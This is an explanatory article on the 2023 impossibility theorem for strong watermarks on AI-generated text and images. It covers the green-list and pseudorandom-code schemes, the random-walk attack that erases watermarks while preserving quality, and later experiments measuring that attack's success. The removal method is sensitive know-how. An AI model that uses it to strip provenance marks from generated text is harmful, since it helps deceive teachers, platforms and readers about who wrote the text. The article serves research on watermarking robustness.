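# "Watermarks in the Sand": The 2023 Impossibility Result for Strong Watermarking of Generative Models

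## What a strong watermark is and what the paper set out to test

A watermark in the output of a generative model (a system that produces text or images on request) is a statistical signal that a program can detect but readers do not notice. In November 2023, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under stated assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any such signal while keeping the quality of the output. Their proof describes a general attack, and they ran versions of it on several published watermarks. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) later reported that automated attacks of this kind succeeded only 26% of the time.

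The six authors are Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and Boaz Barak of Harvard, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese of George Mason University, and Daniele Venturi of Sapienza University in Rome. They take a cryptographer's approach, defining what an attacker may do and what counts as success before arguing about whether a system is secure. Such precise definitions were scarce for watermarks at the time, and much of the paper is spent supplying them.

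### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and then draws one at random. Often several tokens would do equally well. A watermarking scheme has two algorithms. The first uses this freedom to plant a signal by steering which tokens are chosen, and the second looks for that signal afterwards.

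The standard example is the "green list" scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year. Before each new token, the software feeds the previous token into a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a scrambled number. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split looks arbitrary, but anyone who knows the rule can reproduce it. If the rule includes a secret key, only holders of the key can tell green from red.

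In the simplest version the model may pick only green tokens, which produces bad prose. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and half the time the rule would forbid it. So Kirchenbauer and colleagues also give a softer version, which adds a fixed bonus to every green token's score before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The bonus tips the choice towards green when many words would fit, but the model still picks a nearly certain word whatever its colour.

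The detector does not need the model at all. It recomputes the colours from the text and counts. Someone writing without knowledge of the rule will land on green about half the time, so a text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If the text contains G green tokens, the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds that expectation:

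z = 2(G − T/2)/√T

In a passage of 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 144 tokens are green, the excess of 44 gives a z of about 6.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which at this length requires at least 129 green tokens and would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In their test on 200-token passages, the watermarked model produced about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the passages.

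Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. A text that is 72% green, like the one with 144 green tokens out of 200, has a z-score of only 3.1 at 50 tokens but 12.4 at 800. Watermarks are harder to detect in predictable text. "The quick brown fox" has one sensible continuation, whether a model or a person completes it, so there is no choice of words in which to hide a signal. Most of the passages that the detector missed were predictable in this way, typically human text that the model had memorised and was reproducing.

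A second family of text watermarks, which *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes alongside the green list, leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how words are drawn from them. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 40%. An ordinary sampler chooses between them with a random number. The watermarked sampler computes that number from a secret key, so it looks random to anyone without the key. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether the chosen words agree with them more closely than expected by chance. The advantage is that, averaged over all possible keys, schemes such as that of Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023) produce each text exactly as often as the original model would, at least up to some maximum length. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) credits the computer scientist Scott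 Aaronson with another early scheme that, like the green list, uses a key and the preceding tokens.

### Strong and weak, public and secret-key

The green-list watermark survives a good deal of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text, all of it green, in which an attacker who knows the rule changes 200 tokens as damagingly as possible. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because each token's colour depends on the token before it. At least 600 tokens stay green, which gives a z-score of 6.3, still far above the threshold. They estimate that an attacker must change about a quarter of a long text to remove the signal. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) simplified the scheme by using one fixed green list throughout, and proved that this makes it twice as robust to edits.

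Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it is guaranteed to survive only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words or small shifts in the colour of each pixel. At minimum, it must survive copying and pasting. Their paper does not rule out weak watermarks, and people continue to build better ones. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026), for example, presents a scheme that tolerates substitutions and also prevents outsiders from forging the mark.

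A strong watermark has to survive any alteration, even the rewriting of every sentence, by an attacker who has limited computing power and does not significantly damage the quality of the output. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of the result, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) give the attacker only "black-box" access to the watermarked model, meaning the ability to send it prompts and read the answers, and no inside access to any other model of comparable ability. The second restriction is sensible because someone with an equally good model and no watermark on it would have no reason to attack anything.

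Edelman and colleagues think that most settings with a real adversary require a strong watermark, and it is hard to see what would limit how many edits a cheating student or a propagandist makes. The researchers also see uses for weak watermarks. A company that wants to keep machine-written text out of its training data is mostly guarding against text that gets in by accident, which a weak watermark will catch. A weak watermark can also make cheating more of a nuisance, or help trace an exact text or image to its origin.

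The other distinction is who can run the detector. With public detection, anyone can run it, so a social media platform could check posts for itself, but an attacker could also check each removal attempt and stop when one succeeds. With secret-key detection, only someone who holds the key used to plant the watermark can run the detector. The green-list scheme allows either.

Zhang and colleagues prove their result for secret-key detection, the harder case for the attacker. They also help the defender by letting the detector see the prompt as well as the output, and by letting the watermark's designer use the model's internal workings. These advantages should make a scheme easier to build, so proving that a scheme fails even with them also rules out schemes without them.

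### What counts as breaking a watermark

A watermarking scheme must first work when nobody attacks it. Its detector should usually recognise the model's own output and seldom flag anything else. To limit false positives, Zhang and colleagues require that, for any fixed prompt and text, the probability that the detector flags the text under a randomly drawn key is at most a small number, ε_pos.

All the randomness here is in the key, so the bound holds for human writing without any theory of how humans write. The bound also matters in practice, because a university that runs 1,000 honest essays through a detector with a false positive rate of one in twenty should expect about 50 false accusations. At the green-list threshold of z = 4, it should expect about one in every 33,000 essays.

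Low error rates are not enough for security. A company could "watermark" its model by adding the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model" to the end of every answer. The detector would hardly ever err, and anyone could defeat it by deleting a sentence. Hence the definition of an erasure attack. The attacker receives a prompt x and a watermarked output y, and produces a new output y'. The attack succeeds if

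Detect_k(x, y') = 0 and Q(x, y') ≥ Q(x, y).

The first condition means that the detector, using the key k, finds no watermark. In the second, the quality function Q scores from 0 to 1 how well an output answers its prompt, regardless of who or what produced it. Without the second condition, a blank page would count as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues say an attacker "ε-breaks" a scheme if both conditions hold with probability at least ε for every prompt and every model the scheme covers. An attacker without the key can expect to succeed with probability at most 1 − ε_pos, because the detector sometimes flags text unrelated to the key. They also mention a looser version, in which the new output may score slightly below the old one. Real attackers will often need that allowance because they judge quality imperfectly.

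The second condition depends on the original output y only through its score, so y' doesn't have to resemble y. This is the most important choice in the paper. Barak (2023) explains it in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, a short talk given that December, using the example of a student who has asked ChatGPT for an essay. The student just wants an A, so any other essay that would earn the same grade will do.

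Earlier attackers tried to paraphrase the watermarked text while preserving its meaning, which is a harder task. Zhang and colleagues note that such paraphrases often leave stretches of the original intact or make the text worse, and so have had mixed success against watermarks built to survive edits.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues answer the objection that an attack which may change a text's meaning replaces the text instead of removing its watermark. They first argue that an attacker cares about whether the output fits the prompt. Someone who asks for a fake newspaper story about a certain event needs a convincing story that the event took place, and loses nothing if a few details change.

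"Watermarks in the Sand" also argues that no general impossibility result could hold if the attacker had to preserve meaning. Suppose the prompt asks for a story and leaves the characters' names open. A scheme could hide its signal in the names, and an attacker could remove it only by renaming the characters, which would change the meaning. If the prompt had fixed the names, the attacker could not change them, but the scheme could not have hidden a signal in them either.

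I̶t̶ seems right that the student and the propagandist have no grounds for complaint.

The reply is weaker for someone who values a particular text for details the prompt never mentioned, such as an argument that happened to turn out well. If the watermark is in those details, the result doesn't guarantee that they can remove the watermark without losing the details.

### Versions and predecessors

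Zhang, Edelman and colleagues announced the preprint on 9 November 2023 and submitted it to the Cryptology ePrint Archive a week later. At that point they had attacked only three text watermarks, although image watermarks were the kind in wide use. They later added experiments on two image watermarks.

Zhang and colleagues presented the paper at ICML in Vienna in July 2024 under a narrower title, which replaces the preprint's "Generative Models" with "Language Models". The ICML version describes the image results as preliminary, but the theorem applies to images as well as text in both versions.

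Others had claimed limits on detection before, and Zhang and colleagues carefully distinguish their result from these earlier claims. The most similarly worded is an impossibility claim for text watermarks by Sato and colleagues (2023). Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who has unlimited time and can sample from the original model without its watermark, and who therefore hardly needs to remove one.

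Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) and Saberi and colleagues (2023) proved limits on a different kind of tool, the "AI detector" used to guess whether a machine wrote a text. Such a detector relies on differences between human and machine writing, so it must fail as those differences shrink. A watermark detector instead checks for a signal planted with a key, so it could in principle recognise the output of a model that writes exactly as people do.

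For images, Saberi and colleagues also attacked watermarks directly. One of their attacks works on schemes that barely alter the distribution of the model's images, even for a single key. Another works on more schemes, but the attacker must first build a substitute detector, which requires either inside access to the real one or many images with and without the watermark. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2023) proved that attackers can remove classical invisible image watermarks, which make a small, bounded change to a finished picture. Their proof does not cover the many newer schemes that add the watermark while the model is generating the picture.

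Zhang and colleagues do not place these restrictions on the watermark. Their attacker has limited computing power, doesn't need the key or need to know which scheme is in use, and can be weaker than the model under attack. They assume instead that the attacker can judge the quality of an output and make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving that quality.

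## The theorem, its proof and its assumptions

### The attack

Zhang and colleagues give the attacker two tools, which they call oracles because the proof relies only on the tools' answers, not on how the attacker obtains them.

The quality oracle takes a prompt and an output and returns the score Q. It only has to judge quality accurately up to the level of the watermarked model's own answers. In practice, the attacker would use another model to score the outputs.

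The perturbation oracle takes a prompt x and an output y and returns P(x, y), a slightly different output chosen at random. For text, it might blank out a few words and let a small, freely available model fill the gap. For an image, it might repaint a patch. It may fail often. The requirement is that, for every prompt and every output,

Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε_pert,

where ε_pert can be any fixed number above zero. An oracle that makes the text worse nine times out of ten still qualifies, though the attacker will need about ten tries for each usable change.

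The attacker first computes a quality score, q₀, for the watermarked output. In each round, the attacker perturbs the current version and scores the result. If the new version scores at least q₀, it becomes the current version. Otherwise the attacker discards it and perturbs the same version again. After enough rounds, the attacker stops and uses the current version.

Each candidate must score at least q₀, the original score, whatever the previous version scored. Quality can therefore rise and fall between rounds, but small losses can't add up to a score below q₀. The attacker only needs to know in advance an upper limit on the number of rounds required.

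### Why the watermark disappears

The proof models the attack as a random walk on a graph. For a fixed prompt, the graph's nodes are all possible outputs that score at least q₀. An arrow runs from one output to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first into the second, and each arrow is labeled with the probability of that change. When the attacker rejects a candidate, the walk stays where it is.

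The proof requires this graph to be irreducible, which means that the walk can get from any good output to any other without quality ever dropping below q₀. It also requires the graph to be aperiodic, which means that the numbers of steps in which the walk can return to an output have no common divisor greater than one. If every perturbation added or removed exactly one word, a walk that began at a 200-word text would be at a text with an even number of words after every even number of steps, so its position would always depend on where it started. Occasionally swapping one word for another would be enough to make the graph aperiodic.

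By a standard theorem about random walks, if the graph is irreducible and aperiodic, the probability of finding the walk at any given output converges to a fixed value, wherever the walk began. These values make up the stationary distribution. Similarly, after enough shuffles, nobody can work out the original order of a pack of cards. The ε_dist-mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's distribution is within ε_dist of the stationary distribution.

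Neither the attacker's perturbation oracle nor the quality function depends on the key, so, up to the small error ε_dist, somebody could have picked the final text without seeing the watermarked answer. The detector's false positive rate covers such texts, and the detector therefore flags the final text with probability at most about ε_pos. A designer could catch more of these texts only by accepting more false accusations against human writers.

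Zhang and colleagues treat the end of the walk as independent of the key, but the walk also depends on q₀, the score of a watermarked text. A scheme could make the model write at an exact quality level that differs for each key, and its detector could check for that level. If better texts are much rarer than worse ones, most texts that score at least q₀ score almost exactly q₀, so the walk will usually end at a text that the detector flags. Such a scheme would be a strange product, since most keys would hold the model below its best quality. The problem also nearly disappears if quality is scored in coarse grades. With ten possible grades, the probability of a flag after full mixing is at most ten times ε_pos.

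Zhang and colleagues do avoid a related circularity, in which their assumption about the perturbation oracle would depend on the watermark key. They need the graph to be well connected over a range of quality thresholds, and the assumption would depend on the key if they set the start of that range using outputs made with the key in use. Instead, for each model and prompt, they take the median quality over all the keys the scheme could have drawn, and they start the range at the lowest of these medians, q_min.

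### How likely the attack is to succeed

Theorem 2 combines these pieces. Suppose that a scheme has false positive rate ε_pos, that the perturbation oracle preserves quality with probability at least ε_pert, and that the graph is irreducible and aperiodic at every quality threshold from q_min up to 1. Then one and the same attacker removes the watermark, without loss of quality, with probability about

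(1 − ε_pos)/2,

using at most O(t_max/ε_pert) calls to the perturbation oracle. Here t_max is the longest mixing time over all the models and prompts, and the O(…) leaves out a constant factor. Corollary 1 puts in numbers. With a false positive rate of 1/10 and an oracle that succeeds half the time, the attacker wins with probability about 9/20, using O(t_max) calls.

A success rate of 45% sounds modest for an impossibility result. The factor of one half is there because the theorem assumes nothing about outputs that score below q_min, and up to half of the watermarked outputs may do so. The attack might work on those too. Theorem 6 replaces the median with the v-th percentile, so that the guarantee covers all but the worst v% of outputs, and gives the success probability as a product:

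ε = (1 − v/100)(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)(1 − F).

F is the probability that too few candidates pass the quality check for the walk to mix. The attacker can make F as small as desired by running more rounds. If the walk needs 1,000 accepted changes and half of all candidates pass, 2,200 rounds reduce F to about 1 in 100,000. With v = 5, ε_pos = ε_dist = 0.01 and F close to zero, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.93. No attacker without the key could be guaranteed a success probability above 0.99.

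A smaller v requires the graph to be well connected over a wider range of thresholds. This is hard to satisfy at the top of the range, where even the near-perfect answers to a prompt must form a connected graph of their own, and the perturbation oracle must have a fair chance of turning the best answer into another that is just as good. An attacker who can accept a slight loss of quality has an easier task.

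### How long the walk takes

Theorem 2 contains no estimate of t_max for real text or images. Zhang and colleagues instead quote a general bound on the mixing time:

t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) × ln(1/(π_min × ε_dist)) ).

Here π_min is the stationary probability of the least likely output, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the graph has bottlenecks, where only a few routes connect large regions.

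The bound depends heavily on g. For example, with the invented values g = 0.999, π_min = 2⁻²⁰⁰ and ε_dist = 0.01, it is about 143,000 steps, up to the constant. Reducing π_min to 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, as for a text about twice as long, only roughly doubles the bound. Raising g to 0.999999 instead, with π_min still at 2⁻²⁰⁰, increases it to about 143 million steps.

The bound can also be far too high. Suppose a text has 200 places, each with two equally good words, and each step picks a place at random and randomly chooses one of its two words. After 2,000 steps, the chance that any place remains untouched is less than 1%, so the walk has mixed. The general bound for this example, where g is 0.995, is about 29,000 steps.

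Words in real text constrain each other more than this. A story in the past tense cannot move into the present one verb at a time without passing through drafts that use both tenses. If such barriers are common, mixing could take longer than any attacker would wait, and the theorem would be true but of little practical use. But the attack succeeds as soon as the detector's score falls below its threshold, which may happen long before the walk has mixed.

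### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Zhang and colleagues justify the quality oracle by arguing that "verification is easier than generation". The attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to grade an answer, since a model that can write a strong essay should be able to recognise one. They offer this as a rule of thumb and say they have no formal proof.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025), a paper on watermarks in generated programs, argues that the impossibility proof fails for code because checking a program is itself difficult. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, needs two random and four adversarial generators of test inputs for every task, and building such tests requires a state-of-the-art model. This shows that an exact quality oracle for code is unrealistic, but it is a weaker objection to the attack, since the attacker has access to a strong model (the watermarked one) and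 already holds a program that presumably works. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs will catch many errors, though it can miss a rare one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation oracle is the more delicate assumption, because some prompts have only one good answer. If a user asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format, any change makes the answer wrong, so the walk cannot reach another good answer. They reply that nobody can watermark such an answer either, because the model has no choice of outputs in which to hide a signal.

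The reply is correct. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 33,000 can reliably recognise a model's answers to a prompt only if the prompt has at least about 33,000 possible answers. With fewer, the detector would have to flag some of them more often than that rate allows.

But the reply doesn't establish everything the theorem needs. A watermark requires many good answers, and the attack also requires a path of small, acceptable changes between them. A green-list scheme, for example, chooses words as the model writes, so it never has to turn one finished text into another. Zhang and colleagues believe that the two conditions usually go together, which is plausible for essays, where each sentence can be phrased in many ways, but less obvious for a proof or a tightly rhymed poem.

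Another possible gap is easier to close. Some excellent outputs may be disconnected from the rest of the graph because no model would ever write them. Weighting each output by its probability under the model solves this problem, and the proof then works as before.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the balance will shift towards attackers as models improve, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a request has N good answers. The attacker adds the condition that a certain hash of the answer, which can range up to 2²⁵⁶, must be below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average one of them does. If exactly one does, a model that follows the instruction must give that answer and has no choice left in which to embed a watermark. No answer qualifies in about 37% of attempts, so the attacker would try several variants of the hash function,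 and would find N by trial and error.

In November 2023 they added that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions, but models that write and run code now do this routinely. Finding an answer that qualifies is harder. A model could write drafts until one passed, but a watermarked model's drafts would all come from the small watermarked share of the good answers, which probably doesn't include the one it needs. It would have to either drop the watermark or fail to follow the instruction. The experiment illustrates a real conflict, in that the more precisely a model can follow instructions, the less room there is for a watermark. It is weak evidence about how soon this will matter, because no current search method would find the answer when N is astronomically large.

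### What the theorem leaves possible

Provable robustness is possible if an attacker can change only a limited share of the output. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives the best-known method.

An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of the symbols have changed. This redundancy creates a pattern that outsiders can detect. With a pseudorandom code, anyone who has limited computing power and lacks the key cannot tell the codewords from random bits, no matter how many they collect.

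To turn such a code into a watermark, Christ and Gunn treat a text as a string of bits and tie each bit to one bit of a random "seed". Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the seed bit is 1, they raise that chance to 60%, and if the seed bit is 0, they lower it to zero. The average is still 30%, so a random seed leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The text becomes a noisy copy of the seed, accurate where 0 and 1 were equally likely and uninformative where one of them was certain. They use a fresh codeword as the seed for every answer, and the detector tries to decode the text as a damaged codeword.

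The key to Christ and Gunn's code is a secret list of small groups of bit positions. The detector counts the groups whose bits add up to an even number, which is noticeably more than half of them in a codeword and about half in unrelated text. Christ and Gunn prove that people without the key cannot tell codewords from random strings if a well-studied problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard enough, or if a weaker version of that assumption holds together with a second, less standard one.

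Their codes tolerate changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half. The watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half if the text is long and unpredictable enough. It also survives random deletions if the text has few repeated words as well. Earlier undetectable watermarks depended on unbroken runs of text, so a user could defeat them by having the model insert emojis throughout its answer and then deleting the emojis.

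*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends the approach to any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a fixed share of the text. Pseudorandom codes may be unavoidable, since *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that they are, in a formal sense, necessary for any watermark that is both robust and undetectable.

None of this contradicts the 2023 theorem, because the random walk can eventually replace almost everything. In Christ and Gunn's summary of the theorem, a watermarked model always gives some help to someone who wants unwatermarked text.

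Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found the exact limit on the share of changed symbols that any watermark could survive when each symbol is changed independently. For a signal with an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/q, which is one half for bits. Three of the five authors also worked on the 2023 paper.

The proof replaces every symbol with a random one. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so about 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The result is a random string with no trace of the original. A detector that is robust to this much change must flag that string, so it cannot also have a low false positive rate. Francati and colleagues also construct a code that works at every rate below this limit, which shows that the limit is exact. Christ and Gunn's binary codes therefore already tolerate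 as much independent change as any binary code can.

Francati and colleagues present their theorem as a complement to the 2023 one. The earlier result shows that an attacker with the two oracles can eventually remove any watermark, but not how much the attacker must change. The newer theorem quantifies this and needs no oracles, but it applies only to schemes that fit its coding model and does not account for quality. For example, replacing every word of an essay at random would remove the watermark but also ruin the essay.

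An edit can damage an image's watermark without visibly changing the image. Francati and colleagues tested a watermark that hides a pseudorandom codeword in the signs of the random numbers an image model starts from. Noise, blur and heavy compression flipped at most about a third of the signs, and the watermark survived. Slightly cropping the image and resizing it flipped about half of the signs, but the picture looked the same. The decoder never recovered the codeword in more than a thousand tests of this edit.

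They suggest that much greater robustness will have to come from the meaning or structure of the content. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a program that converts a finished output into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Its watermark is meant to survive rewording without altering the distribution of the model's outputs. It would still be a weak watermark, because the attacker in the 2023 theorem can change the meaning too.

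## The removal experiments and the 2025 test of the assumptions

### The first attacks

Zhang and colleagues first ran their attack on texts by Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They gave the model the opening words of news articles and had it write about 200 more tokens under one of three watermarks: the green list, the simplified version with one fixed green list, and the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that does not change the model's probabilities. A weaker model then blanked out short passages and proposed replacements. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, compared each new version with the original. If a version passed, GPT-3.5 checked it for basic errors such as repetition.

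The researchers used GPT-4 only to score the results of the attack. A text got +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred it to the watermarked original, −1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 tends to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers made each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

They later attacked two image watermarks in the same way, using a weaker image model to repaint small patches. Stable Signature builds its mark into the part of the model that produces the final picture, and Invisible Watermark hides one in the frequencies of a finished image. The detection results for images are p-values, the probability that an unwatermarked image would score at least as high by chance.

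| Watermark | Before the attack | After the attack | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (text) | z = 6.24 | z = 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Fixed green list (text) | z = 8.21 | z = 1.46 | −0.081 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues (text) | z = 3.54 | z = 0.75 | −0.068 |
| Stable Signature (images) | p = 0.0000059 | p = 0.059 | −0.088 |
| Invisible Watermark (images) | p = 0.000018 | p = 0.206 | −0.138 |

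The default cut-offs are z-scores of 4 for the green list and 6 for the fixed list, and the attacked texts averaged far below both. The researchers had aimed for a z-score below 1.645, which one in twenty unwatermarked texts exceeds.

However, the watermarks had not vanished completely. Unwatermarked outputs should average a z-score of about zero and a p-value of about 0.5. The average p-value for Stable Signature was just above the usual limit of 0.05. A few high values can pull up an average, so most of those images may still have had p-values below the limit.

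In one example, Llama wrote a watermarked continuation of a news story about Hakeem Butler, a football player trying to impress professional scouts in Indianapolis. Its z-score fell from 7.34 to 5.35 after five accepted changes, 4.59 after ten and 2.78 after fifteen. GPT-4 rated all three altered versions equal to the original. Butler comes by bus "from the middle of Iowa" in the original, but in the later versions he drives from Iowa City down "the I-35 corridor", even though I-35 doesn't go through Iowa City or Indianapolis.

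To check that the attacker still needed Llama's text, Zhang and colleagues had the weaker model write 40 continuations by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. This check did not cover GPT-3.5, which could probably have written the articles at least as well as Llama. But GPT-3.5 only approved or rejected changes, and Edelman and colleagues point out that an attacker could use even a watermarked model for this, because a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a watermark.

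The experiments have other limits. The average GPT-4 scores for text cover only successful attacks, so they do not show how often attacks failed. Slight preferences counted as zero, so GPT-4 could have found most of the attacked texts a little worse without changing the score. The evidence that quality holds steady during the walk comes from only 12 examples. One of the stopping rules used the detector's score, which the theorem does not require and an attacker could not see if the detector used a secret key. Another rule ended the walk once most of the words had changed. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model that repainted the patches was not much weaker than the models under attack. Edelman and colleagues describe the whole implementation as a "proof of concept" that "does not work perfectly or very efficiently".

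### Does the walk mix?

In May 2025, Fabrice Harel-Canada, Boran Erol and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a much more thorough test of the attack and its assumptions. They generated 270 watermarked essays, news articles and stories of around 500 words or more with Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times the size of the one in the 2023 experiments. The prompts ranged from "Write a 500-word story" to a full outline of the plot.

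They tested the green list and two newer schemes. SIR chooses the green words based on the meaning of the preceding text, so that rewording one sentence does less damage to the signal in the next. Adaptive marks mainly the words where the model had a real choice. The attacks used seven kinds of edits, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

Nobody can compute the mixing time for real text, because the graph of possible outputs is too large. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead tested whether an edited text could still be traced to its original. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the attack on one, and asked a language model which answer each edited version came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. A test counted as a success only if the model identified the source of every sample along the walk, regardless of which answer came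 first in the question.

Llama-3.1-70B failed 53 of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved all but four of those, and the reasoning model o3-mini resolved the last four, so the models together traced every text to its source. The researchers then tried 500 sentence edits on answers to very specific prompts, where the two starting texts were very similar. Llama failed 13 of these 54 tests, but the stronger models again resolved every failure.

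In 57,650 samples, no model chose the wrong source in both orders, though random guessing would have produced thousands of such errors. The correct answers were therefore not just the result of passing each failure to a stronger model until one guessed right. The walks had not mixed, so the theorem does not guarantee that attacks of this length succeed.

A text can remain traceable to its original even after its watermark has been removed. One of the essays, about space exploration, had gone through 108 sentence edits. Its wording was almost entirely new, but it made the same points in the same order, and a passage on NASA's Artemis programme made its source recognisable. A green-list detector only counts the colours of tokens, so keeping the outline does not help it detect the watermark. Sentence edits left every text traceable yet removed one of the three watermarks 75% of the time, so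 removal did not require full mixing.

### Can a model judge quality?

To test the quality oracle, Harel-Canada and colleagues compared 795 edited texts with their originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 441 cases, judged 341 pairs to be ties and preferred the edited text in 13. They then asked automated judges whether each edit had preserved the text's quality.

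The best judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on some of these ratings. Its F1 score, which falls when a judge approves bad edits or rejects good ones, was 77.4%. About a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse, according to the human ratings. Llama-3.1-70B, without extra training, approved fewer bad edits (only about 15% of its approvals), but it also rejected many good ones, which lowered its F1 score to 66.9%. The researchers conclude that current models do not fit the rule that "verification is easier than generation".

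F1 weights the two kinds of errors equally, but they affect an attacker differently. If the judge rejects a good edit, the attacker only has to try another, unless the judge rejects so many that the walk gets stuck. Approving a bad edit is more serious because the walk moves among all the texts the judge accepts. Mediocre texts far outnumber good ones, so even a judge that rarely approves bad edits can let the walk end up at a mediocre text. An attacker should therefore prefer a strict judge to the one with the highest F1.

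Calling GPT-4o at every step would have cost too much, so the attacks used a cheaper reward model with an F1 of 69.8%. In a trial with 150 sentence edits, people found that attacks using this model preserved the quality of 48% of the texts, compared with 40% for the best alternative the researchers could run on their own machines.

### How often the attack worked

The study tested three watermarks against seven kinds of edits, for a total of 21 combinations. On average, the attack removed the watermark from 26.1% of the texts. An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at its lowest point would have removed it from 36.4%. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 successfully attacked texts per combination with the originals and judged about 60% of the attacked texts to be worse. The success rate falls to 10.5% if only removals that preserved quality are counted.

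This average includes methods that an informed attacker would avoid, such as replacing single words. The most successful combination, sentence edits against SIR, removed the watermark from 74.7% of the texts, or 48.6% after human review. The highest rates after human review for the other two watermarks were 22.7% for the green list and 18.1% for Adaptive.

The labels for SIR and the green list may be swapped in the table of attack results. The starting scores for SIR there match the green list's scores in another table in the paper, and vice versa. The scores labeled SIR look like green-list z-scores, so the 48.6% probably belongs to the green list.

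The human review is also less precise than these figures suggest. The 48.6% depends on reviewers' approval of 13 out of 20 texts, and with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 61%. People comparing two equally good essays will sometimes prefer the original, so the reviewers would have marked down some of the texts even if the attack had not lowered their quality.

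### Islands of good text

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the graph of good outputs is irreducible, meaning that the walk can reach any good output from any other. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are good answers. To get from one to the other in small steps, the walk would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. Some good answers may therefore be unreachable from others. Human writers have the same problem, and they solve it by going through many bad drafts and half-finished sentences.

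This is a fair objection to the theorem, which assumes that the walk can reach every good output. It weakens the attack less, because the attack only has to find one good output without the watermark. There are countless ways to tell the story of *Star Wars*, and if the watermark is in the wording, nearly all of them lack it. The islands would protect a watermark only if the key influenced which island the model chose, for instance by deciding the plot. Even then, a detector that relied on the plot alone would need many islands to keep its false positive rate low. A request for any story might allow that many, but a narrow essay question probably would not.

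The researchers suggest that the walk could cross between islands if the attacker allowed brief dips in quality or made larger edits. They tried a method that rewrites one sentence and then adjusts the rest of the text to match. It removed all three watermarks less often than plain sentence edits did.

### Comparing the two studies

The UCLA study came closest to a replication when it attacked the green list by replacing short passages, as Zhang and colleagues did. This removed the watermark from 32% of the texts, or 37% if the labels are the wrong way round. A much better model wrote these texts, which were several times longer than those from 2023, but the same kind of model as before proposed the replacements. The stopping rules also differed. Zhang and colleagues ran their walks long enough to bring the average p-value above 0.05, whereas the UCLA researchers fixed the number of steps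 in advance and counted every text still above the detection cut-off as a failure.

The UCLA researchers set that cut-off low, at two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked texts, which for the green list is a z-score of 1.27. A detector with this cut-off would flag about 2% of unwatermarked texts. With the usual green-list cut-off of 4, many more attacks would have counted as successes. In the results that appear to belong to the green list, the average final score was below 4 for all seven kinds of edits.

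The UCLA study is therefore a good guide to how unreliable a cheap automated attack was in early 2025, especially at preserving quality, but it probably understates how often such an attack would have evaded a detector in practice. The UCLA researchers acknowledge that affordable reasoning models could make judges accurate enough for the attack to work. The judges they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. Edelman and colleagues quoted the cryptographers' saying that "attacks only get better" when they predicted this in 2023.

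In *Fragile by Design*, Falahati and Golab treat paraphrasing as a game between an attacker and a watermark's designer. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible, and they argue that robustness breaks down easily even when the paraphraser is imperfect.

### Measurements from 2026

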